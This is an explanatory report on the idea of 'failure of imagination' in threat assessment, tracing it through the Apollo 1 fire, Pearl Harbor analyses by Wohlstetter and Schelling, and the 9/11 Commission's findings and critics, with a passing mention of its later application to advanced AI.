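# Failure of imagination and threats without precedent, from 9/11 to advanced AI

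## What is a failure of imagination?

The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 on the United States, concluded in 2004 that the most important failure before the attacks was one of imagination. A failure of imagination means not taking a possible event seriously enough to prepare for it, because it is unlike anything experienced before. Officials can fail in this way even when they have plenty of information about the danger. Commentators have since applied the phrase to Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and a witness before a US House committee applied it in July 2026 to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The idea is older than the Commission and comes mostly from two earlier disasters, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft in 1967 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

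### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, Florida, to rehearse a launch. The rocket beneath them carried no fuel. Technicians sealed the hatch and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and all three men died.

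Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board of inquiry, told senators that April how so many experienced people had missed the danger. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), Borman and his colleagues had studied fire in flight at length before an earlier mission, and their remedy was to vent the cabin into the vacuum of space. They had not given similar thought to fire during a test on the ground. Borman had not considered the test hazardous and did not believe that anyone in the test organisation or the programme office had. He called this "the unfortunate trap through which we fell".

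Because the test was not labelled hazardous, no fire, rescue or medical team stood by, and neither the crew nor the workers on the pad had a procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The hatch opened inwards, and the extra cabin pressure held it shut with a force of about 2,400 pounds. Engineers were already designing a faster, outward-opening hatch, but they wanted it for spacewalks. Borman thought it would have saved the crew. The chairman of the inquiry, Floyd Thompson, told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that the rules in force reserved the word "hazardous" chiefly for work with self-igniting fuels. Staff had classed a test of the same spacecraft in a vacuum chamber as hazardous because of the vacuum.

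Others involved described the same gap. Time magazine quoted a NASA engineer who called it "our blind spot". It also quoted J. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft, who said that danger in a test without fuel would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension".

Writers often credit Borman with the phrase "a failure of imagination". IMDb's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1998), a page of dialogue from the television drama, lists it as a line spoken by the actor who plays Borman at a re-created hearing. In the Senate transcript, the real Borman speaks of a trap and of things overlooked, though he may have used the phrase when he testified to a House committee the day before. Senator Stephen Young asked him whether the lapse was not simply negligence. Borman told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that one could call it that, but that he would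 prefer "oversight", and that he took a full share of the blame. Young had a point, because saying that nobody imagined a disaster can make it sound like nobody's fault, even when somebody should have imagined it.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Five years before the Apollo hearings, Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, published *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. The 9/11 Commission's report cites her book prominently, as Zarate and Sokolski (2009) point out in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert. Wohlstetter was puzzled that the American government had a great deal of information about Japan and was surprised anyway. She concluded that it had relevant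 material but also too much irrelevant material.

She described this as a problem of signals and noise. A signal is a clue that points to an adversary's action or intention to act. Noise is the surrounding mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues, which point in wrong directions. Nothing in an incoming report marks it as one or the other. In December 1941, intelligence analysts were scattered among the separate military services and had good evidence for every one of the wrong interpretations. Some of the messages that later writers called unmistakable warnings were ambiguous at the time, and a few did not fit an attack on Hawaii.

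In hindsight, the signals look far clearer than they were to anyone on duty, because people forget the noise first. In a passage reprinted on the blog SKMurphy (2018), Wohlstetter compares the historian to a reader of detective stories who turns to the last page first and then finds the clues easy to pick out.

Wohlstetter added that a signal is especially hard to hear for someone listening for a different one, and here the argument moves from information to imagination. A. R. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for American intelligence officers, describes a military intelligence paper from about the time of the attack. The paper predicted gigantic fleet actions somewhere in the Pacific and allowed for Japanese cruisers raiding merchant ships in the Gulf of Panama, but it did not mention Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii. An analyst working from it would have had no category for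 a clue about such a fleet.

Northridge describes an American professor who said in a public talk on 5 December that Japan would attack the United States, probably that weekend, and would almost certainly send a diversionary naval raid against Hawaii. The professor had no access to secrets and relied on newspapers and the experience of having lived in Asia. The story shows that an informed outsider could conceive of the attack. It is weaker evidence that the government should have acted on the forecast, since an official who heard the talk would also have heard many other confident forecasts, most of which predicted something else.

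### From unfamiliar to ignored

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book and moved the weight of the argument from the reading of signals to the expectations that people bring to them. In his view nobody had been asleep in 1941. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong." Planners were so busy thinking through the obvious Japanese moves that they did not hedge against the move Japan made. Schelling blamed a tendency to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, and he described how the confusion works:

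1. Planners have never seriously examined some contingency, so it is unfamiliar to them.
2. Because it is unfamiliar, it looks strange when somebody raises it.
3. Because it looks strange, they think it improbable.
4. Because they think it improbable, they see no need to examine it seriously, and they ignore it.

The error lies in the third step, where the planners turn a fact about their own experience into a claim about the world without having learned anything about the adversary. The first two steps only describe the planners' state of mind, and may describe it correctly. The fourth is ordinary prioritizing, since nobody can prepare for everything, but it also goes wrong when the harm would be great enough to justify guarding against a small chance. The reasoning is also circular, because ignoring the contingency keeps it unfamiliar, so it looks just as strange the next time. Psychologists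 later described a related habit, the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Schelling did not claim that the attack had been likely all along. It was a long shot for Japan, he granted, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack "hardly appears reckless". The point is easier to see as a multiplication:

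P(raid on Hawaii) = P(war) × P(raid on Hawaii, given war)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of war at 1 in 10 and the chance of a raid on Hawaii, if war comes, at 1 in 5. The raid then has a 1 in 50 chance, and a busy planner might reasonably put it aside. If war becomes nearly certain, the chance of the raid rises to nearly 1 in 5. The raid seems as strange as before, so a planner who judges the danger by how strange the raid seems will miss a nearly tenfold rise.

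If people have watched carefully for something over many years and never seen it, its unfamiliarity is some evidence that it is unlikely, but Schelling was criticizing planners who had not looked.

### Four forms of the failure

Schelling did not think failure of imagination explained every surprise. In his account, governments can be surprised by contingencies that occurred to no one, but also because everyone assumed somebody else was handling them, because an alarm had gone off so often that somebody disconnected it, or because intelligence was too sensitive to give to the people who needed it. People use "failure of imagination" loosely for several of these. For clarity, this report separates four forms, though the Commission did not draw this division.

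| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nobody thinks of the event. | The organisers of the Apollo 1 test did not consider a cabin fire on the ground. |
| Dismissal | People think of it and judge it too unlikely. | Speakers at a conference on "Peace in the Pacific", held on the weekend of Pearl Harbor, saw little or no likelihood of American military involvement there. |
| Underestimation | People accept the danger but misjudge its size or nearness. | Many Americans in 1941 saw Japan as an adversary but thought it unable to harm them seriously. |
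| Inaction | People never turn the idea into warning signs, plans or defences. | Some US officials had thought of aircraft as weapons before 2001, but the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drew up no list of signs to watch for. |

The examples from 1941 come from Northridge, who thought a false picture of the Japanese did more than anything else to blind the United States. Americans told each other that Japanese industry could only copy and that Japanese pilots saw too poorly to fly or bomb. Meanwhile, foreign military observers in China saw that Japan had accurate artillery, well-trained infantry and a powerful army air force. Northridge was relying on memory rather than a measure of public opinion. If the recollection is right, novelty was only part of the problem, because there was plenty of evidence of Japanese competence but people preferred the stereotype.

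A single disaster can involve more than one form of failure, and which one applies sometimes depends on how broadly we describe the event. NASA had thought hard about fire in a spacecraft, but not about fire in a spacecraft on the ground. If we describe the danger broadly as spacecraft fire, this was underestimation, because the agency knew of the danger but misjudged where it would occur. Under the narrower description of a spacecraft fire on the ground, NASA had not imagined the danger at all.

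### What counts as unprecedented

An unprecedented threat is a danger of a kind or scale that has never been recorded, though parts of it may have occurred before. Whether a threat is unprecedented also depends on how it is described, because the description determines which past events count as the same kind of thing.

To estimate how likely an event is, forecasters compare the new case with a set of past cases, called a reference class. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the event happened. If it happened in 4 of 200 cases, the base rate is 2 per cent.

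Before the attacks of 2001, a forecaster who looked for cases of hijackers deliberately crashing airliners into buildings would have found no completed case, and so a base rate of zero. But the attackers combined methods that had a long record. Hijackers had seized hundreds of aircraft since the 1960s. Suicide bombers had driven trucks full of explosives into the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, and al-Qaeda, the group behind the 2001 attacks, had used truck bombs against the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998. In 1987, a former airline employee had deliberately brought down a Pacific Southwest airliner from on board.

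The Apollo fire also looks different depending on the reference class. Borman told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of testing experience in pure oxygen, and the spacecraft that burned had spent about 62 hours in oxygen without an arc or a spark. Anyone who took those hours as the reference class saw a clean record. But John Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, counts at least seven oxygen-related fires in American test facilities, four of them in roughly the two years before the astronauts died. These show that fires in pure oxygen had happened before, though they don't give a base rate without the number of tests that ended safely.

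No rule determines the correct reference class. Any event is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, and almost any event has precedents if it is described loosely enough. A sensible forecaster chooses the class by causes, asking what would have to be present for the event to occur. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition. A congressional account that NASA publishes gives only one explanation for the missing hazard label, which is that officials believed they had removed every source of ignition. The earlier fires were directly relevant to that belief, whether or not they had happened in a spacecraft on a launch pad.

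Choosing precedents by their causes is much easier after the event. It is easy to see now that the carrier raid on Pearl Harbor was a new combination of old elements. Japan had opened a war in 1904 with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, and British carrier aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940. A planner in 1941 had to pick those two precedents out of all the others without knowing which combination the enemy would try, and most combinations of familiar elements never happen.

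## What did the 9/11 Commission find that officials had failed to imagine?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. In the executive summary of their report, the five Republicans and five Democrats on the 9/11 Commission unanimously called the attacks a shock that should not have been a surprise, because Islamist extremists had given plenty of warning that they meant to kill Americans in large numbers. The commissioners thought officials had failed to grasp how many people al-Qaeda might kill and how soon, and had never worked through the possibility that it would use airliners as weapons.

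### Four failures and the idea of proportion

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, names four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination was mostly a failure to understand how grave the threat was. The failure of policy was that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration made terrorism its overriding security concern or gave the Defense Department the job of ending al-Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan. The failure of capabilities was that the government relied on institutions left over from the Cold War and did little to expand or reform them. The failure of management was that agencies did not pool what they knew. The commissioners compared them to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

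The Commission linked the government's policy to how large a threat officials imagined. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the commissioners that they had understood Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, to be dangerous, and the commissioners believed them. Yet officials in both administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. The Commission found no sign that anyone offered Clinton the intermediate choice of stationing troops or intelligence officers in or near the country. It inferred that such measures, if anyone considered them, must have seemed out of proportion to the threat. On this account, leaders can be sincerely worried and still fail in imagination if they picture a danger too small to justify the measures needed to stop it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because officials also had other reasons to hold back, including the difficulty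 of finding bases in neighbouring countries.

### A group that had killed fewer than 50 Americans

The 9/11 Commission counted fewer than 50 Americans killed by al-Qaeda and its affiliates before the attacks, including those who died in the 1998 embassy bombings and the October 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. The government took the group seriously, but less seriously than it would have taken even a third-rank enemy state. The commissioners thought the government's effort to contain Serbia between 1995 and 1999 was modest, yet it was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al-Qaeda. As far as the commissioners could tell, no polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or in the first eight months of 2001.

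The number of people an enemy has already killed is a poor guide to what it intends. The US government can correct a mistaken impression of a threat with a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the intelligence agencies that Congress notices and that often starts an argument. In July 1995 the agencies used one to predict terrorist attacks inside the United States, naming the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. Over the next two years they learned that bin Laden, whom they had seen as a financier of other people's terrorism, led a group that had its own commanders and chose its own targets. They left this out of a six-page update in 1997, which had three sentences about bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda.

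The agencies completed no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. (The 9/11 Commission's executive summary says there were none after 1995, apparently because it did not count the update.) Analysts wrote many good papers on narrower subjects, and in August 2001 the president received an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US". But nobody fully described al-Qaeda's strategy or the scale of the threat. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recognised this gap in late 2000. In July 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, the unit that tracked terrorist groups and ran operations against them, set up a branch for strategic assessments, but it had trouble finding ten analysts for it. The branch's chief started work on 10 September.

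Without an estimate to argue over, the government never settled how big the problem was. On 25 January 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, asking for a meeting of cabinet-level officials. According to *From Threat to Threat* (2004), an earlier chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, Clarke wanted them to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest worry that "chicken little" alarmists were exaggerating. The officials first met on al-Qaeda on 4 September. In a note to Rice that day, Clarke described one school of thought that implicitly treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and another that saw it as the point of radical Islam's spear.

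The nuisance view had serious defenders. Paul Pillar had been head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999. In a book that the 9/11 Commission's *Notes* cite, published several months before the attacks, Pillar warned against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism. Such labels, in Pillar's view, did not fit most of the terrorism that the country was likely to face, or most of its costs. The claim about costs holds only if the chance of a very large attack is tiny, as some rough arithmetic shows. A score of deaths every 18 to 24 months comes to between 10 and 13 a year. An attack that kills 3,000 people adds about as many to the expected yearly toll even if its chance in any one year is only 1 in 300:

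3,000 × 1/300 = 10

Anyone who judged the danger from al-Qaeda's record would have left this term out, because the record contained no such attack.

Even Clarke may have pictured something too small. In the September note, Clarke asked decision-makers to imagine a future day when "hundreds of Americans lay dead in several countries, including the US". The 9/11 Commission remarked that Clarke did not write "thousands". One phrase in a memo is weak evidence, especially since Clarke was trying to rouse colleagues, not estimate deaths, and the same note warned of a "big attack, with lots of casualties". But an official who wanted to cause alarm had good reason to choose the largest number that seemed credible. Deaths spread across several countries also sound more like the embassy bombings than like the attacks a week later. The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), from an earlier congressional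 investigation, similarly describes a prevailing assumption in the government as a whole that attacks of such magnitude could not happen in the United States.

The same government had mobilised against terrorism less than two years earlier. In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. Television news covered both stories. The FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, shared information freely, and some intelligence reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material. The 9/11 Commission thought this happened partly because people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and partly because everyone knew the authorities had caught at least one real terrorist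 on American soil. In the summer of 2001 Tenet and Clarke's group again raised the alarm loudly, but nearly all of their warnings stayed secret, and the wider government did not respond as it had before.

### Aircraft as weapons, 1994 to 2001

The commissioners found a good deal when they traced what officials had known and thought about terrorists using aircraft as weapons.

In 1994 a private plane crashed on the south lawn of the White House, and an Algerian group hijacked an airliner. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the hijackers most likely meant to blow it up over Paris, but may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The evidence for the Eiffel Tower plan is thin, because it comes from press speculation based on a passenger's report, according to the Commission's endnotes. Early in 1995 police in Manila uncovered a plot to blow up a dozen American airliners over the Pacific.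 One of the plotters, Abdul Hakim Murad, told them that he and Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, had also talked about flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

In 1996, after the crash of TWA Flight 800, Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation security. The Gore Commission consulted many experts inside and outside government. Its members reported mainly on the danger of bombs on aircraft, the method of the Manila plot, and also criticised the lax screening of passengers and their carry-on items. They did not mention suicide hijacking or the use of aircraft as weapons.

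Clarke had been worrying about attacks from the air since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, when the Defense Department declined to contribute to an air defence plan and he tried to build one with Treasury Department resources. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies heard of a Libyan group that wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, and in September they circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. They could not confirm either report. The 9/11 Commission noted that an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, thought the Libyan plan improbable because the Libyans had no aircraft with the range to reach New York.

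Also in 1998, Clarke ran an exercise on paper in which terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from a base in Virginia, but they would need the president to tell them when they could fire, and no mechanism existed for getting that decision. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise ended with no clear resolution of the problem.

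Suicide hijacking then appeared by name. The FAA had considered it a potential threat as early as 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*. On 4 August 1999 the agency's intelligence office summarised what it knew about a possible hijacking by bin Laden's followers and listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios. Its analysts judged this unlikely, and their argument went roughly as follows:

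1. Al-Qaeda would hijack an aircraft in order to free captured extremists, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", who was in an American prison.
2. To free prisoners, hijackers have to negotiate.
3. Hijackers who kill themselves and their hostages cannot negotiate.
4. Al-Qaeda would therefore use a suicide hijacking only as a last resort.

The analysts' reasoning holds if one accepts its first step. An intelligence report to Clinton in December 1998 gave them some evidence for that step by linking bin Laden to just such a plan. The step also fit the long history of hijacking, in which hijackers usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. But al-Qaeda had already carried out suicide attacks with truck bombs, and a suicide bomber has nothing to negotiate. The analysts compared the scenario with past hijackings, when they could also have compared it with al-Qaeda's past attacks.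 The 9/11 Commission commented that intelligence analysts might have helped clarify what kind of dialogue al-Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessments of hijacking scenarios.

In January 2000 Clarke held a meeting of the government's counterterrorism group that dealt largely with a possible al-Qaeda hijacking. That March a Justice Department lawyer, apparently acting on private initiative, wrote a 34-page analysis of the law on shooting down aircraft. The 9/11 Commission quoted the lawyer's view that a fuelled Boeing 747 had to be considered "capable of destroying virtually any building located anywhere in the world". So at least one official had understood how powerful the weapon was, though the analysis was about the law, not al-Qaeda.

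In early 2001 the FAA discussed suicide hijackings with airline and airport officials but told them there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction", as OODA Loop (2004) reported from the Commission's preliminary findings. The 9/11 Commission found that a circular to airlines that year mentioned hijackings intended "to free terrorists incarcerated in the United States". Airline crews were trained to follow the Common Strategy, which told them to delay and if necessary accommodate hijackers, because long hijackings tended to end peacefully. The Commission's staff explained in *Staff Statement No. 4* that the strategy was based on the assumption that hijackers make negotiable demands and do not intend to die.

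The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, also imagined aircraft being used as weapons and developed exercises to counter them, though it had no intelligence of any such plot. During preparations for a 2001 exercise called Positive Force, someone proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner would arrive from overseas and crash into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the proposal early because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The 9/11 Commission found that even in the scenarios they kept, planners assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, giving them time to identify the target and send up interceptors, but all four flights hijacked on 11 September took off from American airports.

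### Four steps against surprise attack

Intelligence agencies had spent decades after Pearl Harbor learning how to see a surprise attack coming, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission talked to several leading practitioners and found that almost all versions of their methods had four elements:

1. Imagine how an enemy might carry out a surprise attack.
2. List the warning signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities.
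3. Collect intelligence on those signs where it is feasible to do so.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to hear of them sooner.

The commissioners then compared each step with what the government had done about aircraft.

The first step was the job of the Counterterrorist Center, which had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks. Its analysts never studied how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and they never tried a red team analysis, in which a group plans an attack as the enemy would. The commissioners believed that a red team would soon have noticed that the attackers needed someone both willing to die and able to fly a large jet, and that terrorists had never used such a person before. According to Zenko's *Top Ten Findings of the CIA Inspector General’s Report on 9/11*, the inspector general's investigators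 later also found no study of aircraft as weapons, as distinct from ordinary hijackings. They found only one paper in which the analysts who worked most closely on al-Qaeda had tested alternatives to their usual view, and most of those analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury" of such work. A paper to check the main assumptions about bin Laden was planned for the following year.

Once somebody sees that the attackers need a pilot, the warning signs are easy to list. Suspected terrorists might train to fly large jets or try to buy advanced flight simulators. The Center drew up no such list, so it did not ask other agencies to watch for these signs, and nobody was looking for them when they appeared. On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters about the number of people of interest to investigators who were taking aviation courses in the state. According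 to the Joint Inquiry, the agent suspected a coordinated effort by bin Laden to place students in such courses, and asked headquarters to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and consider seeking visa information on the schools' students. Headquarters did none of this before the attacks.

In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school. Officials briefed Tenet on the case under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The 9/11 Commission concluded that the news had no effect on warnings because nobody had set up the system to recognise what it might mean. The Phoenix agent, working alone and from local cases, had in effect identified a telltale sign of an attack and asked for intelligence to be collected on it.

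The agencies had no instructions to look for groups planning a suicide hijacking, which weakens the FAA's statement that there was no indication of any.

The fourth step was defence, and neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts examined how well the whole system would stand up to terrorists in control of an aircraft. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats. In the Commission's view, any serious study of a suicide hijacking would have suggested changes such as stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and different advice to crews. The Commission noted that a computer system did select ten of the nineteen hijackers for closer checks, but these applied only to their checked baggage. Planners had in mind a passenger who wanted to put a bomb in the hold, so the checks did nothing to stop someone from taking over the cockpit with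 a small knife.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the methods for warning of surprise attack "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". One reason was that they had been developed with the Soviet Union in mind. A 1992 study for Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, recommended stronger arrangements for warning, but the proposals languished under his successors. The Counterterrorist Center then took on the work for terrorism. In *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), the CIA Office of Inspector General described the Center's nearly exclusive focus on operations and tactics, which produced many successes but left it weak on strategy. The Commission also found that nobody in government had the job of warning about dangers inside the country.

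The commissioners found that analysts did apply the methods in one important case, al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts could therefore use the old methods against a new enemy, and they did so for weapons that officials already considered catastrophic. Officials did not think of airliners that way.

The conclusion that the methods were "not really tried" is well supported, since the absence of the studies, lists and instructions is documented. It is harder to show that trying them would have helped. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. The 9/11 Commission accepted in its executive summary that it could not know whether any step would have defeated such flexible plotters, though it was confident that nothing the government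 did between 1998 and 2001 had even delayed them.

### Which form of failure

By "failure of imagination," people usually mean something close to absence, the form of the failure in which nobody thinks of the event. Of the four forms, absence has the least support in the Commission's evidence.

| Finding | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials saw al-Qaeda as dangerous but did not expect thousands of deaths. | Underestimation | They accepted the threat and misjudged its size and nearness. |
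| The agencies produced no national estimate on terrorism after 1997. | Inaction | They had new information about bin Laden but did not turn it into a judgement that the government had to debate. |
| The Gore Commission did not mention suicide hijacking. | Absence or dismissal | Silence is consistent with either. |
| The Learjet exercise of 1998 led to no clear resolution. | Inaction | Officials saw the gap in air defence and left it open. |
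| FAA analysts judged suicide hijacking unlikely in 1999. | Dismissal | They thought of it, and gave a reason for setting it aside. |
| Planners rejected the exercise with an airliner hitting the Pentagon. | Dismissal | They thought it unrealistic. |
| NORAD planned only for hijacked aircraft from overseas. | Underestimation | Planners accepted the danger but assumed that they would have time to respond. |
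| Nobody carried the aircraft scenario through the four steps. | Inaction | The idea never became a list of signs, a request for intelligence or a defence. |

Some of these cases could go in another row. NORAD's planning looks like a case of absence if the event is defined narrowly as an attack by an aircraft hijacked inside the United States. That label would be wrong for the government as a whole, because the Learjet in Clarke's scenario came from Atlanta.

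### The call to make imagination routine

The people who did think of aircraft as weapons mostly did so by chance or on their own initiative. The Justice Department lawyer was interested in a legal question. The Phoenix agent had noticed a pattern in local cases. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that the idea had come more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. None of them had the authority to make other agencies act on it. Clarke came closest to having that authority, but he did not or could not get protecting airliners from hijackers onto the national agenda.

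The commissioners wrote that imagination is not a gift people usually associate with bureaucracies, and they called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". They meant more than hiring someone with unusual ideas. An agency would have the standing task of working out how an enemy might attack, and of carrying the most dangerous possibilities through to warning signs, collection and defences. (The CIA had already set up a unit for unconventional analysis, the Red Cell, on 12 September 2001.)

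An agency can imagine far more attacks than it can guard against. The four steps partly address this problem because some cost much less than others. The Commission recognised that changing NORAD's whole posture to deal with suicide hijackers, before anyone had carried out such an attack, would have been expensive and hard to win support for. Asking FBI offices to report suspected extremists who were learning to fly large jets would have cost very little, and officials could have done it while still believing that a suicide hijacking was unlikely.

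## Was imagination the right diagnosis of 9/11?

In a review essay published in the winter of 2004-05, Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, wrote that the first nine chapters of the 9/11 Commission's report should become a basic text for students and officials. He was less impressed by the report's discussion of four failures, objecting that the commissioners neither explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks nor identified the officials responsible. Other critics doubt that imagination was the main problem. Some point out that officials had imagined such an attack, and others that it stands out from thousands of other possibilities only in hindsight. Still others think the government knew enough and failed to act.

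### "Somebody did imagine it"

On 16 May 2002 Condoleezza Rice told reporters she didn't think anybody could have predicted that terrorists would use "a hijacked airplane as a missile". According to the White House transcript, *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing* (2002), she said all the reporting had been about "traditional hijacking", in which hijackers hold passengers and bargain for the release of prisoners. When a reporter asked whether the president's briefings had covered the earlier talk of flying planes into CIA headquarters and the Eiffel Tower, Rice said it had not come up.

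By September, congressional hearings had revealed a 1998 intelligence report about using aircraft as weapons, and a reporter asked Rice about her earlier statement. "Somebody did imagine it. Right," she replied, in the White House's *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2002). She said that the report predated the administration and that she had learned of it only well after her May briefing. She also asked how anyone could have weighed it against hundreds of reports about car bombs. Salon's *A 9/11 question for Condoleezza Rice* (2005) was still rebutting her original claim almost three years after she made it.

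The claim is false of the government as a whole. The FAA had analysed suicide hijacking by name in 1999, and an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis came even closer to the actual plot in the weeks before the attacks. The supervisor wanted a warrant in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student agents had arrested in August. When an agent at headquarters complained that the request was worded to get people "spun up", the supervisor said that was the intention, and that the aim was to stop somebody flying an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The agent replied that no such attack was coming. Jensen's *An Analysis of Failure* quotes the exchange from the Commission's report.

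Rice's narrower claim, that the analysts she was reading had described hijacking only in the traditional way, is better supported. The 9/11 Commission found that even Richard Clarke, who had run the exercise with the hijacked Learjet, told her on 23 March 2001 that terrorists might set off a truck bomb, their "weapon of choice", on Pennsylvania Avenue, and that it would destroy the West Wing. People in several agencies had thought of the airliner attack, but the idea had not reached the officials who set priorities.

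The 9/11 Commission itself wrote that suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". The objection that people had already imagined such an attack therefore refutes the popular version of the diagnosis, in which nobody had thought of it, but the Commission never held that version.

### One scenario among thousands

Clarke had testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among a vast number. Paul Pillar, the former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, made a similar argument to Congress in *Statement of Paul R. Pillar to the Joint Inquiry* (2002). He said analysts faced huge numbers of fragmentary reports that they could piece together in countless ways, and that "the alarm bell would never stop ringing" if they always chose the most alarming way.

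Pillar also wrote that, since the mid-1990s, public discussion had tended to equate the terrorist danger to American territory with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would kill large numbers of people. Almost every exercise in responding to terrorism used a chemical or biological scenario. Planners had therefore thought about mass deaths at home, but from unconventional weapons. This is a problem for the view that the government simply needed more imagination, because much of its imagining was about a different kind of catastrophe.

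The federal judge Richard Posner, who reviewed the Commission's report for the New York Times in August 2004, was more pessimistic in a book the following year. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) summarises his view that there were strong limits on what anyone could do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that the country had probably already reached them. Tyrrell, in *Posner Is Dead Right About 9/11*, traces the book to a remark by the historian Paul Johnson, who compared intelligence reports to spy novels with the last chapter missing.

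The hindsight objection is strong against the claim that officials should have predicted the attack of 11 September, including its date and targets, but weaker against the claim that they should have prepared for suicide hijacking. By the summer of 2001 they had already narrowed the range of threats. According to Rice's chronology in the White House briefing, the FAA sent airlines a series of circulars between June and August. In one, at the end of July, it told them that terrorist groups were known to be planning and training for hijackings.

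An official who accepts that a hijacking is possible has only a few scenarios to consider, not a hundred thousand. The main ones are that the hijackers bargain with their hostages, blow up the aircraft or crash it into something. The instructions to airline crews covered only bargaining. Even without predicting such an attack, officials could have seen that these instructions might be disastrous if hijackers meant to crash the aircraft.

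### Thirty-six briefings

Bruce Hoffman, a counterterrorism specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified on 20 May 2026 at the House Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing to Review the 9/11 Commission Intelligence Recommendations*. In *Testimony From Bruce Hoffman on Reviewing the 9/11 Commission* (2026), he questioned whether 9/11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. Hoffman said the article on bin Laden that the president received in August 2001 was the thirty-sixth such warning that year. He concluded that even the best intelligence does not matter if political leaders are unwilling or unable to act on it, and he thought Israel's experience before October 2023 taught the same lesson.

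The 9/11 Commission described the August article as the thirty-sixth item in the president's daily brief that year to concern bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. The president had therefore heard about the group often, but mostly not about the danger of an attack at home.

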